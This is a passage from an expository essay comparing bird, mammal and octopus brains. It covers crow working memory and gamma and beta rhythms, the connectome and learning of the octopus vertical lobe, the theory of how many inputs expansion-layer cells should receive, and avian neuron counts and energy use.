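Stacho and colleagues suggested that similar circuits explain why birds and mammals have such similar perceptual and cognitive abilities. That is plausible for perception but much less so for reasoning or planning, because the NCL lacks the pattern. Güntürkün, who took part in the study, has since suggested more narrowly, with other colleagues, that a layered sheet may be the best architecture for mapping signals from the eyes, ears and skin. A map needs neighbouring neurons to process neighbouring points, and a sheet makes that easy. But the researchers do not calculate how much worse a patchwork would do, so the idea that the sheet is optimal is still a guess.

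At the largest scale, areas of the pigeon pallium form tightly connected local groups joined by a few well-connected hubs, much as in mammals. Güntürkün and colleagues point out that many species, clever or not, have such a network, probably because it lets signals travel efficiently. This kind of network therefore can't explain why some animals are better than others at solving new problems.

### The NCL and the prefrontal cortex

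The prefrontal cortex lies at the front of the mammalian brain and the NCL near the back of the bird brain, but they have similar connections and functions. Both receive information from all the senses and send signals to areas that prepare movements. Damaging either area or disrupting it with drugs impairs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. Neurons in the NCL respond to categories such as "long" and "short", to abstract rules and to quantities, including zero.

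The NCL and the prefrontal cortex also have the densest supply of dopamine fibres in the pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues think these fibres carry feedback about which actions succeeded and help the area select the information that matters. An animal that learns by trial and error needs this feedback where it holds the relevant information. This is the closest the comparison comes to a shared learning algorithm. But the main recordings from crows were made after the birds had mastered a task and did not track changes in the connections between neurons, so they don't show the rule by which the neurons learned.

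Crows may also have a more specialised NCL than other birds. According to *Oscillations without cortex* (Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues, 2022), the region that contains the NCL has become subdivided in crows much as the prefrontal cortex has in primates. Nobody yet knows how the neurons inside the NCL connect to one another.

### Working memory in crows and monkeys

The best comparison of neural activity uses a task that Timothy Buschman and colleagues designed for monkeys. The animal sees two to five coloured squares for 0.8 seconds, then an empty screen for one second. When the squares reappear, one has changed colour and the animal has to pick it. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, gave a version of the task to two carrion crows and estimated that they could remember about four squares, much like rhesus monkeys.

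In *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021) recorded from 362 NCL neurons in two crows doing this task. The birds were right 96% of the time when there was one square on the side of the screen where the change occurred, 78% with two and 58% with three. Extra squares on the other side made little difference, which suggests that each half of the brain has its own limit. Monkeys show the same pattern. Hahn and colleagues estimate that the number of squares the crows remembered peaked at about three, when four were on the screen, so "about four" slightly overstates their capacity.

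Of the 362 neurons, 249 signalled the colour of a square while it was visible and 94 did so during the delay. In earlier experiments on both monkeys and birds, some neurons had kept firing throughout the delay, and researchers took this to be how the brain holds a memory. Hahn and colleagues found no neuron that fired throughout the delay. Most signalled the colour only briefly, but at any moment some neuron was signalling it, and the population as a whole kept the information. When the birds chose wrongly, the neurons had signalled the colour weakly while the squares were visible and not at all during the delay.

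The neurons signalled each colour less clearly when there were more squares. Hahn and colleagues traced this to divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down the response of each one. In the simplest case, a neuron's response to two squares is the average of its responses to each alone. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a red square, 10 for a blue one, and 10 for a second square shown alone. When both squares are shown, it fires (20 + 10)/2 = 15 times a second if the first is red and (10 + 10)/2 = 10 if it is blue. The difference between its responses to red and blue falls from 10 to 5 times a second, so the colour is harder to read from the neuron's activity.

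This model also predicts that if a neuron fires *r* times for the first square alone and *p* times for the second alone, adding the second will change the response from *r* to (*r* + *p*)/2, a change of (*p* − *r*)/2. Plotted against *p* − *r* for many neurons, the change should fall along a line with a slope of 0.5. Using standardised versions of these quantities, Hahn and colleagues found a slope of 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the delay. The lines accounted for only 39% and 34% of the variation, so averaging describes the population better than it describes individual neurons.

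Hahn and colleagues call the computations in the two animals "virtually the same", and at this level the data support them. It is less clear how much the match means for intelligence. Fruit flies also use divisive normalisation, so almost any nervous system may do it. The similarity also depends on details of the task. In a similar experiment, another team found that neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex signalled where the squares were and almost nothing about their colour. A limit of three or four squares is also not obviously useful to either animal. If normalisation causes the limit, crows and monkeys may share it because they share a mechanism, not because a small memory is best.

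### Brain rhythms

The electrodes also picked up rhythms, which arise when many neurons become active and quiet together. In mammals, gamma rhythms (above about 30 cycles a second) are thought to come from a loop in which excitatory neurons activate inhibitory ones, which then briefly silence the excitatory neurons. In many models, the layers of the cortex matter for these rhythms because the tiny electrical currents of neurons lying side by side in the same direction add up to a signal that electrodes can detect.

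In their 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues analysed recordings from the NCL, where the neurons are not lined up this way. Of the 305 working electrodes, 82% showed gamma rhythms that changed with the task. The rhythms came in bursts, which were far more frequent than in the same signals scrambled in time. Gamma bursts were most common just after the bird had seen the squares and increased again just before it had to choose. Bursts of beta, a slower rhythm of about 13 to 19 cycles a second, peaked in the middle of the delay. *Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout* reports that gamma and beta bursts also seem to have different functions in monkeys. One interpretation is that gamma accompanies storing and retrieving information, while beta protects it in between.

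The crows' rhythms changed differently from those of primates when there was more to remember. In humans and monkeys, gamma gets stronger with each extra item and beta gets weaker. In the crows, each extra square weakened gamma and strengthened beta while the birds viewed the squares and during the delay. Gamma bursts became more frequent with more squares, as in monkeys, only at the end of the delay. Hahn and colleagues say that the drop in gamma is a problem for virtually every model of working memory.

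Neurons that point in different directions might cancel out each other's signals when several groups are active, making gamma look weaker than it is. But gamma's rise at the end of the delay counts against this, and the firing of single neurons did not increase with more squares until then either. The crows might instead have remembered squares shown together as a single picture, while the monkeys in some experiments saw items one after another. The crows also had to hold their heads still without restraint, which may have weakened some of the effects, and the researchers did not control for eye movements. These possibilities make it uncertain whether birds use the rhythms differently, but it is much clearer that a brain can produce them without layers.

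### Neurons that respond to number

Bird and mammal neurons also respond to quantities in similar ways. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* compares recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, the association cortex of monkeys and the NCL of crows. In all three, some neurons are tuned to a particular number. A neuron tuned to three fires most for three dots, less for two or four, and less still for one or five. Neurons tuned to larger numbers respond to a wider range around them. The animals' choices follow the same pattern, since they distinguish two from six more easily than five from six, and two from three more easily than seven from eight.

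Birds and mammals may have converged on one solution here too, but the ability to judge quantity is too common to be strong evidence about intelligence. Ditz and Nieder note in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (2020) that fish, amphibians and insects can also tell quantities apart. Pigeons make the same kinds of error as monkeys. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded single neurons in pigeons that were matching displays by number, and reported signals for number in a visual area that comes well before the NCL in the processing pathway.

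A harder task links the neurons more closely to flexible behaviour. In *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, Kirschhock and Nieder (2022) trained crows to peck the number of times shown by a display. Some neurons signalled how many pecks the crow was about to make. When a crow made a mistake, the neurons' combined activity predicted whether it would peck too few or too many times, so this activity reflected the crow's plan rather than just what it had seen.

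### Memory and sleep

Mammals appear to store lasting memories in stages. The hippocampus records an event quickly, then replays the pattern during sleep in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples, which seem to help the neocortex store it. Güntürkün and colleagues (2024) argue that birds may store lasting memories differently. They write that birds lack ripples and two other sleep rhythms found in mammals (spindles, which involve the thalamus, and the hippocampal theta rhythm), and have no connection between the hippocampus and the NCL that could play the same role as the mammalian one. A brain-scanning study of sleeping pigeons also found no activity in the hippocampus.

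The claim about ripples was already out of date, because Payne, Lynch and Aronov (2021), in *Neural representations of space in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, had recorded them in tufted titmice, relatives of the chickadee that also hide seeds. They also found place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The ripples appeared while the birds slept, and nobody had recorded them in a bird before (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Brain Region Draws Map for Food-Caching Birds*). In an interview, Payne called both ripples and place cells "surprisingly similar across mammals and birds" (Cashin-Garbutt, 2024, *Could food-caching birds help elucidate memory formation?*).

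The pigeon scans are compatible with this because scanners measure slow changes in blood oxygen and might miss a ripple, which lasts only about a tenth of a second. Species may also differ. In a bird that does not hide food, Payne and colleagues found fewer neurons that responded to location, and those neurons carried less information about it. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* identifies this bird as the zebra finch and reports that flying barn owls have place cells too. In all three species, place cells occur at the front of the hippocampus, which seems to correspond to the upper part of the rodent hippocampus.

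Finding ripples does not prove that birds consolidate memories as mammals do. If the hippocampus has no direct link to the NCL, the signals would have to take another route, perhaps through the sensory areas, which connect with both. The titmouse recordings also do not show whether birds have spindles or a theta rhythm in sleep. So there is still some evidence that birds have a different memory system, but it is weaker than Güntürkün and colleagues suggest.

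Experiments on chickadees show what a single memory looks like in a bird's hippocampus. When a chickadee hides a seed at a site, a small, distinctive set of neurons fires, and much the same set, or "barcode", fires when it retrieves the seed (*Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*). Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, point out that the barcode seems to return only once the bird has begun to retrieve the seed. That looks more like recognising a place on arrival than recalling it beforehand, as the bird would have to do to plan a journey there.

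The crow hippocampus also resembles that of most mammals in how little its neurons respond to abstract categories. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* reports that hippocampal neurons in two crows hardly responded to number, unlike neurons in the NCL. Neurons that respond to abstract categories also seem to be missing from the hippocampus of nonhuman mammals, but they make up about 12 to 15% of the neurons recorded there in humans.

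### Four features that may be hard to replace

Güntürkün and colleagues use these comparisons to ask which parts of a brain are necessary for complex cognition. They propose four features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately, and call them "hard to replace":

- a large number of neurons in the association areas of the pallium;
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply of dopamine to the association areas;
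- working memory that depends on changing patterns of activity, such as bursts of gamma and beta.

A neocortex is not on the list, and they consider it dispensable.

Güntürkün and colleagues describe their list of four features as speculative, and pigeons show why. Pigeons have an NCL with a dense dopamine supply, the same sensory columns as owls and the same kind of large-scale network as mammals. The drawing used to illustrate the four features is even of a pigeon brain. Yet pigeons do worse than corvids in tests of learning and transfer. An area like the prefrontal cortex and a good dopamine supply may therefore be necessary for complex cognition, but they are clearly not enough. Crows do have more association neurons than pigeons. It is unclear whether the two also differ in their working-memory rhythms, because the evidence for these rhythms in the NCL comes from two crows. Recording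 from pigeons on the same task would help to show whether the rhythms are linked to intelligence or are common to birds in general.

Another problem is that Güntürkün and colleagues chose the features on the list after comparing the brains, so some of the matches could be due to chance. They expect to add more features, and one candidate is the link between the pallium and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Parrots have an enlarged relay between the two, and great apes have one in a different place. But parrots and corvids do not have a larger cerebellum than other birds, so it is unclear what the larger relay does.

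The argument that a neocortex is dispensable is stronger, because one exception is enough to show that something isn't necessary. Crows plan, use rules and hold several items in mind with an association area that has no layers, so flexible cognition does not require layers there. But every clever bird has layer-like circuits in its sensory areas. Layers in association areas might also make learning faster or allow a brain to grow much larger, and the experiments on crows did not test either possibility.

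Showing that a feature is hard to replace requires knowing the alternatives, and comparing birds with mammals can't reveal many of them because both lineages built on the same inherited pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest comparing clever and less clever species within the same group, and ask whether their list would hold for animals outside the vertebrates.

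## How does an octopus brain learn and control behaviour?

An octopus controls its movements partly with its brain and partly with circuits in its arms. Much of its learning depends on the vertical lobe, which spreads incoming signals over millions of tiny cells and then gathers them onto far fewer output cells. Insects and vertebrates have learning circuits with a similar layout. Theorists have calculated how many inputs each tiny cell in such a circuit should receive, and their result fits flies and the vertebrate cerebellum well, but not the octopus.

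### Where the neurons are

In 1963 the zoologist J. Z. Young published a count of the neurons in the common octopus, and researchers still rely on it.

| Part | Neurons (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight arms | 350 million | 67% |
| Two optic lobes, which process vision | 130 million | 25% |
| Central brain | 42 million | 8% |

Each arm has about 44 million neurons, as many as the whole central brain. The vertical lobe has 25 million cells, more than half of those in the central brain. Visual information travels from the optic lobes through the superior frontal lobe to the vertical lobe, which sends its output to the subvertical lobe beneath it. Other lobes lower down organise movement.

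Those movement centres differ from the ones in vertebrates. A monkey's motor cortex, for example, contains a rough map of the body, so stimulating one spot moves a finger and stimulating another moves the foot. In 2009, Letizia Zullo and colleagues stimulated the higher movement centres of freely moving octopuses and found no such map. Weak currents produced simple actions, stronger ones added further parts of the body, and no spot controlled one arm on its own.

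### What the arms do without the brain

An octopus arm has no joints and can bend anywhere, so the brain would have to do an enormous amount of calculation to specify the position of every part. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connections between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord or touched its skin. The arm reached out much as it does in an intact octopus, with a bend that formed near the base and travelled toward the tip. The brain can therefore start a reach while circuits in the arm control most of the details.

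The suckers also have their own reflexes. Nir Nesher and colleagues reported in 2014 that freshly amputated arms, which keep moving for about an hour, gripped almost anything except octopus skin. They gripped a skinned octopus arm, so a chemical in the skin probably stops an octopus's arms from sticking to each other. Intact octopuses sometimes grabbed amputated arms by the skin, which suggests that the brain can override the reflex.

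Researchers can now block signals between an octopus's arm and its brain without cutting the arm. *Octopus ‘hypnosis’* (2025) describes how to make the animal go limp and still, then inject chilled magnesium chloride at the base of the arm. The injected arm still responds to stimulation, but the response does not spread to the rest of the animal. Researchers can use fine wires to record from the arm's nerve cord during the response. *Neural responses to light stimulation in the octopus arm* (2025) describes recordings from nerve cords removed from young octopuses. Researchers shone light on the tissue while recording from the tract that links arm and brain, and found that the arm responds to light as well as to touch and taste.

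These experiments show that an arm can produce reflexes and ready-made movements, but not that it can solve a new problem by itself. When Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze in 2011, the animals learned to guide one arm to food that they could see but the arm could not yet touch, which requires the brain. Vertebrates divide the work in a similar way, since a cat with a severed spinal cord can still make stepping movements on a treadmill, but octopuses have a much larger share of their neurons outside the brain.

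### Inside the vertical lobe

In the 1960s and 1970s, Young and the anatomist E. G. Gray described the vertical lobe as a simple network of incoming fibres, small cells and large output cells. They could not follow individual branches from cell to cell, so nobody knew how many inputs a small cell received.

Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, supplied that number by making a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. They cut a block from one octopus's vertical lobe into 892 slices, each 30 millionths of a millimetre thick, and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. With the help of machine learning, they then traced 516 cells and fibres through the stack and marked their synapses. Signals take this route:

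1. About 1.8 million fibres bring information, mostly visual, from the superior frontal lobe.
2. Each fibre contacts about 12 *simple amacrine cells*, small neurons with a single unbranched extension. The lobe has about 22 million of them, 89% of its cells, and each receives a signal from only one fibre.
3. The same fibres contact *complex amacrine cells*, which have branches and combine dozens to hundreds of inputs. The lobe has only about 400,000 of these.
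4. Both kinds of cell connect to about 65,000 large neurons, the lobe's only output.

The first steps are called fan-out because 1.8 million fibres supply 22 million cells. The last step is called fan-in because there are nearly 400 small cells for each large neuron. Bidel and colleagues counted 160 simple cells and six complex ones on one short stretch of a large neuron's branch.

The simple cells excite the large neurons, and the complex cells probably inhibit them. Some fibres that seem to belong to complex cells contain the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and some large neurons show a brief inhibitory signal after the input fibres are active. Since complex cells combine so many inputs, they could measure the overall level of activity and subtract it, which might let an octopus recognise the same object in bright and dim light.

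Signals in the traced circuit travel almost entirely in one direction. Bidel and colleagues found fewer loops than random connection directions would produce, and all the loops they found involved fibres that seem to release modulating chemicals. Signals could still loop back through other lobes. For example, fibres that contact only the complex cells may come from the subvertical lobe, which receives the vertical lobe's output. Young speculated that such fibres carry pain signals.

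The block came from a single octopus and contained less than a ten-thousandth of the vertical lobe, and most of the traced cells extended beyond it. The figure of 12 simple cells per fibre is therefore an extrapolation, which assumes that the fibres rarely branch and that the lobe's five sections, or lobules, are wired alike. A smaller block from another lobule of the same animal had the same kinds of connection, and earlier recordings had shown similar synapses in all five lobules. The finding that each simple cell has one input is firmer, because all 50 contact sites the researchers checked on these cells had exactly one.

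### Learning to leave something alone

In the 1950s, Brian Boycott and Young removed the vertical lobes of octopuses and tested whether the animals could learn not to attack a crab shown with a white square, which signalled an electric shock. Octopuses without the lobe still saw, moved and hunted normally, but they learned to hold back only when the trials came close together, and they soon forgot. Graziano Fiorito and Raymond Chichery reported in 1995 that damage to the lobe also impaired octopuses' ability to learn by watching each other, though researchers dispute whether they can do this.

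In *A Learning and Memory Area in the Octopus Brain* (2003), Hochner, Brown and colleagues found a process that could store such lessons. They kept slices of the vertical lobe alive and stimulated the incoming fibres with rapid bursts of electrical pulses. Afterwards, a single pulse produced a larger response than it had before. This lasting increase in the strength of synapses is called long-term potentiation (LTP), and many neuroscientists think it underlies memory in the mammalian hippocampus.

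In the octopus, LTP occurs where the incoming fibres meet the small cells. Bidel and colleagues think it mainly affects the simple cells, because the fibres' contacts with them are on average over six times as large as those made only with complex cells. The best-known LTP in the hippocampus depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein that detects when both sides of a synapse are active together. LTP in the octopus does not need this receptor. Instead, the small cells make nitric oxide, a gas that passes back into the fibre's ending and makes it release more transmitter. The gas also reactivates the enzyme that produces it, which could keep the synapse strong for a long time. *Characterization of nitric oxide in Octopus maya nervous system* reports signs of the same enzyme in the vertical lobe of another species, and notes that blocking the enzyme impairs octopuses' memory for sights and textures.

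Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008), in *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, tested whether living octopuses use long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses, to learn. They trained the animals to stop attacking an object that brought punishment. Before training, they cut the pathway into the vertical lobe in some octopuses and stimulated it in others, strongly enough to strengthen synapses throughout the lobe. The octopuses with the cut pathway learned more slowly and the stimulated ones learned faster, but both groups remembered less the next day.

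That result makes sense if a memory consists of some synapses being stronger than others. Stimulating all of them at once leaves no room for such differences, so the octopus has little to recall. The lobe's output seems to inhibit attacks, so the faster learning may only mean that strengthening all the lobe's inputs made the octopus hold back more often, whatever it saw. Shomrat and colleagues concluded that the vertical lobe is needed to form long-term memories and influences short-term learning, but that the octopus stores the two kinds of memory in separate places.

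An octopus also needs a signal that an attack went badly. The vertical lobe contains fibres that probably release serotonin, which makes LTP easier to induce. Bidel and colleagues suggest that punishment releases serotonin, which helps strengthen the synapses carrying the sight of the object the octopus attacked. Their unpublished results suggest that dopamine has the opposite effect on LTP. In vertebrates, such chemicals also signal whether an outcome was good or bad, so the two lineages may learn from reward and punishment by broadly similar rules. But researchers have inferred the octopus's rule mainly from brain slices and anatomy, and nobody has watched these synapses change while an octopus learns.

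### The same layout in insects and vertebrates

Insects learn about smells in their mushroom bodies. In a fruit fly, about 50 channels, each carrying a different kind of odour signal, connect to about 2,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells, which converge on a few dozen output cells. In the vertebrate cerebellum, incoming mossy fibres send signals to granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the human brain. The granule cells converge on Purkinje cells, which each receive about a hundred thousand times as many inputs as a granule cell.

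| | Octopus vertical lobe | Fruit fly mushroom body | Mammalian cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cells | 22 million simple amacrine cells | 2,000 Kenyon cells | Billions of granule cells in humans |
| Inputs to each small cell | 1 | 6 or 7 | About 4 |
| Main site of learning | Where inputs meet small cells | Where small cells meet outputs | Where small cells meet outputs |

The octopus differs from the other two in how many inputs each cell receives and where learning takes place. The site of learning varies even between cephalopods that inherited the same layout. *Alternative Sites of Synaptic Plasticity* (2011) reports that the common cuttlefish has the same three-stage vertical lobe as the octopus, but that its synapses change where the small cells connect to the output cells, as in flies and mammals.

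### Why spreading signals out helps

To see what the extra cells can do, suppose an octopus should attack shapes that are bright or tall, but not both. Let *B* be 1 for a bright shape and 0 otherwise, and *T* be 1 for a tall shape and 0 otherwise. An output neuron multiplies each signal by the strength of its connection, *w*₁ or *w*₂, and triggers an attack if the total *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*T* exceeds a threshold *θ*.

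The neuron must not fire when a shape is neither bright nor tall, so *θ* cannot be below 0. It must fire when a shape is only bright or only tall, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *θ*. But then their sum also exceeds *θ* and the octopus attacks shapes that are both bright and tall, so no choice of strengths solves the problem.

Now suppose there is also a small cell that becomes active only when both signals arrive. If the three connections have strengths of 1, 1 and −2 and the threshold is 0.5, the totals are 0 for neither feature, 1 for either one alone, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for both. The octopus therefore attacks only when exactly one feature is present, as it should. The new cell helps because it combines two inputs and has a threshold, whereas a cell that only copied *B* or *T* would not help.

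The same principle applies to larger circuits. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover showed that an output that adds up *N* independent signals can usually learn to sort up to about 2*N* random patterns into two arbitrary groups. A large population of small cells, each responding to a different combination of inputs, can raise *N* far above the number of incoming fibres. It also helps if each pattern activates only a few of the small cells, because learning one pattern then changes few of the synapses used for another.

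### The best number of inputs

Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal degrees of synaptic connectivity*, asked how many inputs each small cell should receive. They measured the variety in the small cells' activity by its dimension, roughly the number of independent signals that the cells carry between them. If *M* cells vary equally, and *r̄*² is the average of the squared correlations between pairs of cells, then

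dimension = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*r̄*²).

Suppose a fly has 2,000 Kenyon cells and 50 independent odour channels. If each cell had one input, two cells picked at random would share a channel one time in 50. Their correlation would be 1 if they shared a channel and 0 otherwise, so *r̄*² would be 0.02. The dimension would be 2,000/(1 + 1,999 × 0.02), or about 49, so the 2,000 cells would carry no more variety than the 50 channels. If mixing inputs and adding a threshold reduced *r̄*² to 0.005, the dimension would rise to about 180.

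Giving each cell a few more inputs quickly removes the duplicates, because there are only 1,225 ways to choose two channels out of 50 but about 100 million ways to choose seven. With too many inputs, however, cells share more of them and respond more alike. Two cells with seven random inputs share about one of them on average, while two cells with 25 share half. The best number is therefore small. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that the dimension was greatest at about the numbers anatomists had counted, roughly seven for a fly's Kenyon cell and four for a granule cell.

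This is close to the kind of evidence that could show a circuit is near an optimum, since two distant lineages come close to the best value calculated under stated limits. But the result depends on choosing to maximise dimension. In locusts, each Kenyon cell receives signals from about 400 of the 800 input neurons. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* argues that this is also best, because connecting to half of the input neurons maximises the number of inputs by which two cells differ. By that measure, a fly's Kenyon cells should each have 25 inputs. *Flexible neural connectivity under constraints on total connection strength* proposes another measure, the number of ways a cell could divide a limited total strength among its synapses. With several measures available, a researcher can probably find one that suits either insect, so agreement with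 a single measure is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Development may also fix the number of inputs per neuron largely regardless of what is best for the circuit. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* describes experiments that changed the ratio of input neurons to Kenyon cells in flies. The Kenyon cells kept nearly the same number of claws, the endings that receive their inputs. Natural selection could still have favoured a number that usually works well, but the individual fly does not adjust it to suit its own circuit.

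### Does the octopus fit the prediction?

An octopus's simple cell has one input, although the theory suggests it should have several. The formula gives 22 million simple cells with one input each a dimension of at most 1.8 million, no more than the number of fibres that supply them. The simple cells also respond roughly in proportion to their input, so they do not add the kind of threshold that solved the problem of the bright and tall shapes.

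The mismatch is even greater because the octopus learns at the synapses onto its simple cells. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated that a small number of inputs is best when the synapses onto the small cells stay fixed. If a teaching signal can adjust those synapses, dense wiring becomes better, because learning can pick out the useful inputs. Yet the octopus's simple cells have the sparsest wiring possible.

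Bidel and colleagues suggest that the octopus mixes signals with groups of cells. Several hundred simple cells and a few complex ones run together in a bundle, and each bundle might act as one Kenyon cell. Nitric oxide could build up in a bundle when many of its cells are active together, strengthening their synapses as a group. But a bundle that only adds up its cells' signals has no advantage over a large neuron that does the same, so something in the bundle would have to act as a threshold. There also seem to be too few bundles for an expansion. If each has 300 simple cells and no cell belongs to two bundles, the lobe has only about 74,000 bundles for its 1.8 million fibres.

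I think the simple cells are more likely to act as adjustable connections. A fibre that reaches 12 of them could then have a different connection strength through each, and so affect different output neurons differently. The vertical lobe would resemble a perceptron, an early kind of artificial neural network that learns by adjusting one layer of connections, and the complex cells would subtract the background. A perceptron can't solve the problem of the bright and tall shapes unless an earlier stage has combined the two features. The superior frontal lobe might do that, but nobody has yet mapped its connections in this detail. Testing octopuses on such problems while recording from both lobes would help to decide between the two explanations.

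The single input to each of the octopus's small cells therefore counts against the view that all such circuits converge on one optimum. This design may be the best one for a different job, as the gerbil's and the owl's codes for locating sounds may be, or it may simply be good enough. The theory cannot yet distinguish these possibilities because it assumes that the small cells exist to mix their inputs.

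### What the octopus shares with vertebrates and what it lacks

Octopuses and vertebrates both have learning circuits in which signals spread from a few neurons to many and then converge on a few. Both also have synapses that strengthen with use, a process called long-term potentiation (LTP), and chemicals that seem to signal reward or punishment. *The vertical lobe of cephalopods* (2015) treats the circuit layout as convergent evolution but notes that the neurons, transmitters and mechanisms of LTP vary widely between species. Hochner and colleagues also interpreted LTP in the octopus as convergent. The wiring is better evidence of convergence than LTP, because octopuses and vertebrates probably inherited changeable synapses from a common ancestor.

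The resemblance to insects may be partly inherited. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) compared gene activity in young octopuses and fruit flies, and found that cells from the vertical lobe resembled one type of Kenyon cell. If the vertical lobe and the mushroom body descend from the same ancestral centre, the octopus's resemblance to the fly is only weak evidence that few designs work, and its resemblance to the cerebellum is much stronger evidence. But the cells may resemble each other only because they do similar work, as may be true of neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium.

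The octopus has nothing like the neocortex. The cell bodies of the vertical lobe form an outer rind, and bundles of their fibres run inward in rough columns, but the rind lacks the neocortex's layers, which pass signals back and forth. Nor has anyone identified an area that functions like the prefrontal cortex or the NCL. There may be no such area, or researchers may not have looked in the right way, since they have only just begun recording from the brains of awake, moving octopuses.

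Recording an octopus's brain activity is difficult because the animal has no skull to hold equipment in place, and its arms can reach anything on its body. *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) counts recording from freely moving octopuses as a significant advance. Electrodes in the vertical lobe system, connected to a data logger under the skin, can now record for up to 12 hours. Some of the recorded activity resembles patterns in mammals, but the large waves that occur about twice a second do not match any previously reported activity.

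In 2023, Aditi Pophale and colleagues recorded brain activity in sleeping octopuses and found that quiet sleep alternates with bouts of about a minute in which the skin changes colour and brain activity closely resembles that of waking. This activity was most pronounced in the superior frontal and vertical lobes. During quiet sleep, the same lobes produced brief rhythms like the spindles of mammalian sleep, which many researchers link to memory. The recordings do not show whether octopuses also use sleep to store memories, which would be a striking convergence with mammals.

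Octopuses have no prefrontal area. If they could still do what that area does in mammals, this would be strong evidence that many brain designs can work. The closest evidence so far comes from the cuttlefish tests of waiting and source memory. Until octopuses or cuttlefish pass tests of working memory and planning like those that crows have passed, the missing area might mean either that intelligence does not need one or that cephalopods lack the abilities it supports.

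## Do birds get more cognition out of each neuron and each unit of energy?

Birds probably get more cognition than mammals from the same amount of energy, but it is unclear how much more. A raven has about a sixth as many neurons in its pallium as a chimpanzee has in its cortex, and pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian ones.

If two brain designs do the same job equally well, the one that uses more energy is not optimal on energy. It may still be on the Pareto frontier if it does better on another measure, such as surviving injury. The design that uses less energy isn't necessarily optimal either, because a third might use even less. This argument requires that the two brains really do the same job. Unlike the argument from convergence, it doesn't depend on how independently they evolved, because a single design that uses less energy is enough to show that the other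 isn't optimal on energy.

### Counting neurons

Anatomists used to count a brain's cells by hand in very thin, stained slices, which was slow and prone to error, according to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the isotropic fractionator. The researcher grinds a piece of preserved brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, stirs them into a known volume of liquid and counts the nuclei in a few drops. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons. Researchers estimated that one hemisphere of a carrion crow's pallium has 501 million cells, of which 67%, or 336 million, are neurons. Bird red blood cells also have nuclei, so the researchers had to recognise those nuclei by their long shape and leave them out.

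Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues used this method on 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A rook's brain weighs about as much as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons. However, some of the counts come from very few animals, and the one for the blue-and-yellow macaw comes from a single bird.

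Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. Güntürkün and colleagues put the share at 62% in parrots and 78% in songbirds, against 19% in primates (the human figure). The songbird figure looks too high for crows, since a rook has about 0.8 billion of its 1.5 billion neurons in the pallium, or a little over half. The difference is still large, because most mammalian neurons are in the cerebellum.

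These two advantages narrow the gap between clever birds and apes but don't close it. Ravens have about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and keas (New Zealand parrots) have 1.28 billion, while chimpanzees have 7.4 billion.

In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) asked whether it matters where in the pallium the neurons are. They counted neurons in one hemisphere of four birds from each of six species. They treated the mesopallium and nidopallium as association areas because most of the tissue there receives no direct signals from the senses. The table doubles their counts to cover both hemispheres.

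| Species | Weight of pallium (g) | Pallial neurons (millions) | Neurons in association areas (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 4.2 | 817 | 660 |
| Carrion crow | 4.3 | 672 | 544 |
| Hooded crow | 4.6 | 604 | 476 |
| Ostrich | 15.0 | 416 | 248 |
| Chicken | 0.9 | 124 | 91 |
| Pigeon | 0.7 | 80 | 62 |

The ostrich has the largest brain of any living bird, but its neurons are so sparse that a crow has about twice as many neurons in its association areas. Crows also have more association neurons than pigeons, because they have eight to ten times as many neurons overall and both birds have about four-fifths of their pallial neurons in the association areas.

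Louis Lefebvre of McGill University and colleagues tested the link with behaviour more widely by combining neuron counts with more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds trying new foods or new ways of feeding. Across 99 species, birds with more pallial neurons innovated more, even after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry and for how closely ornithologists had studied each species. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because small brains tend to be the densest. Dense packing therefore seems to help only because it lets a bird carry more neurons.

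### Energy per neuron

The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about a fifth of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared brain glucose use in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that the average per neuron varied by only 40%. If every neuron uses about the same amount of energy, a mammal can have more neurons only by finding more food or using less energy in the rest of its body.

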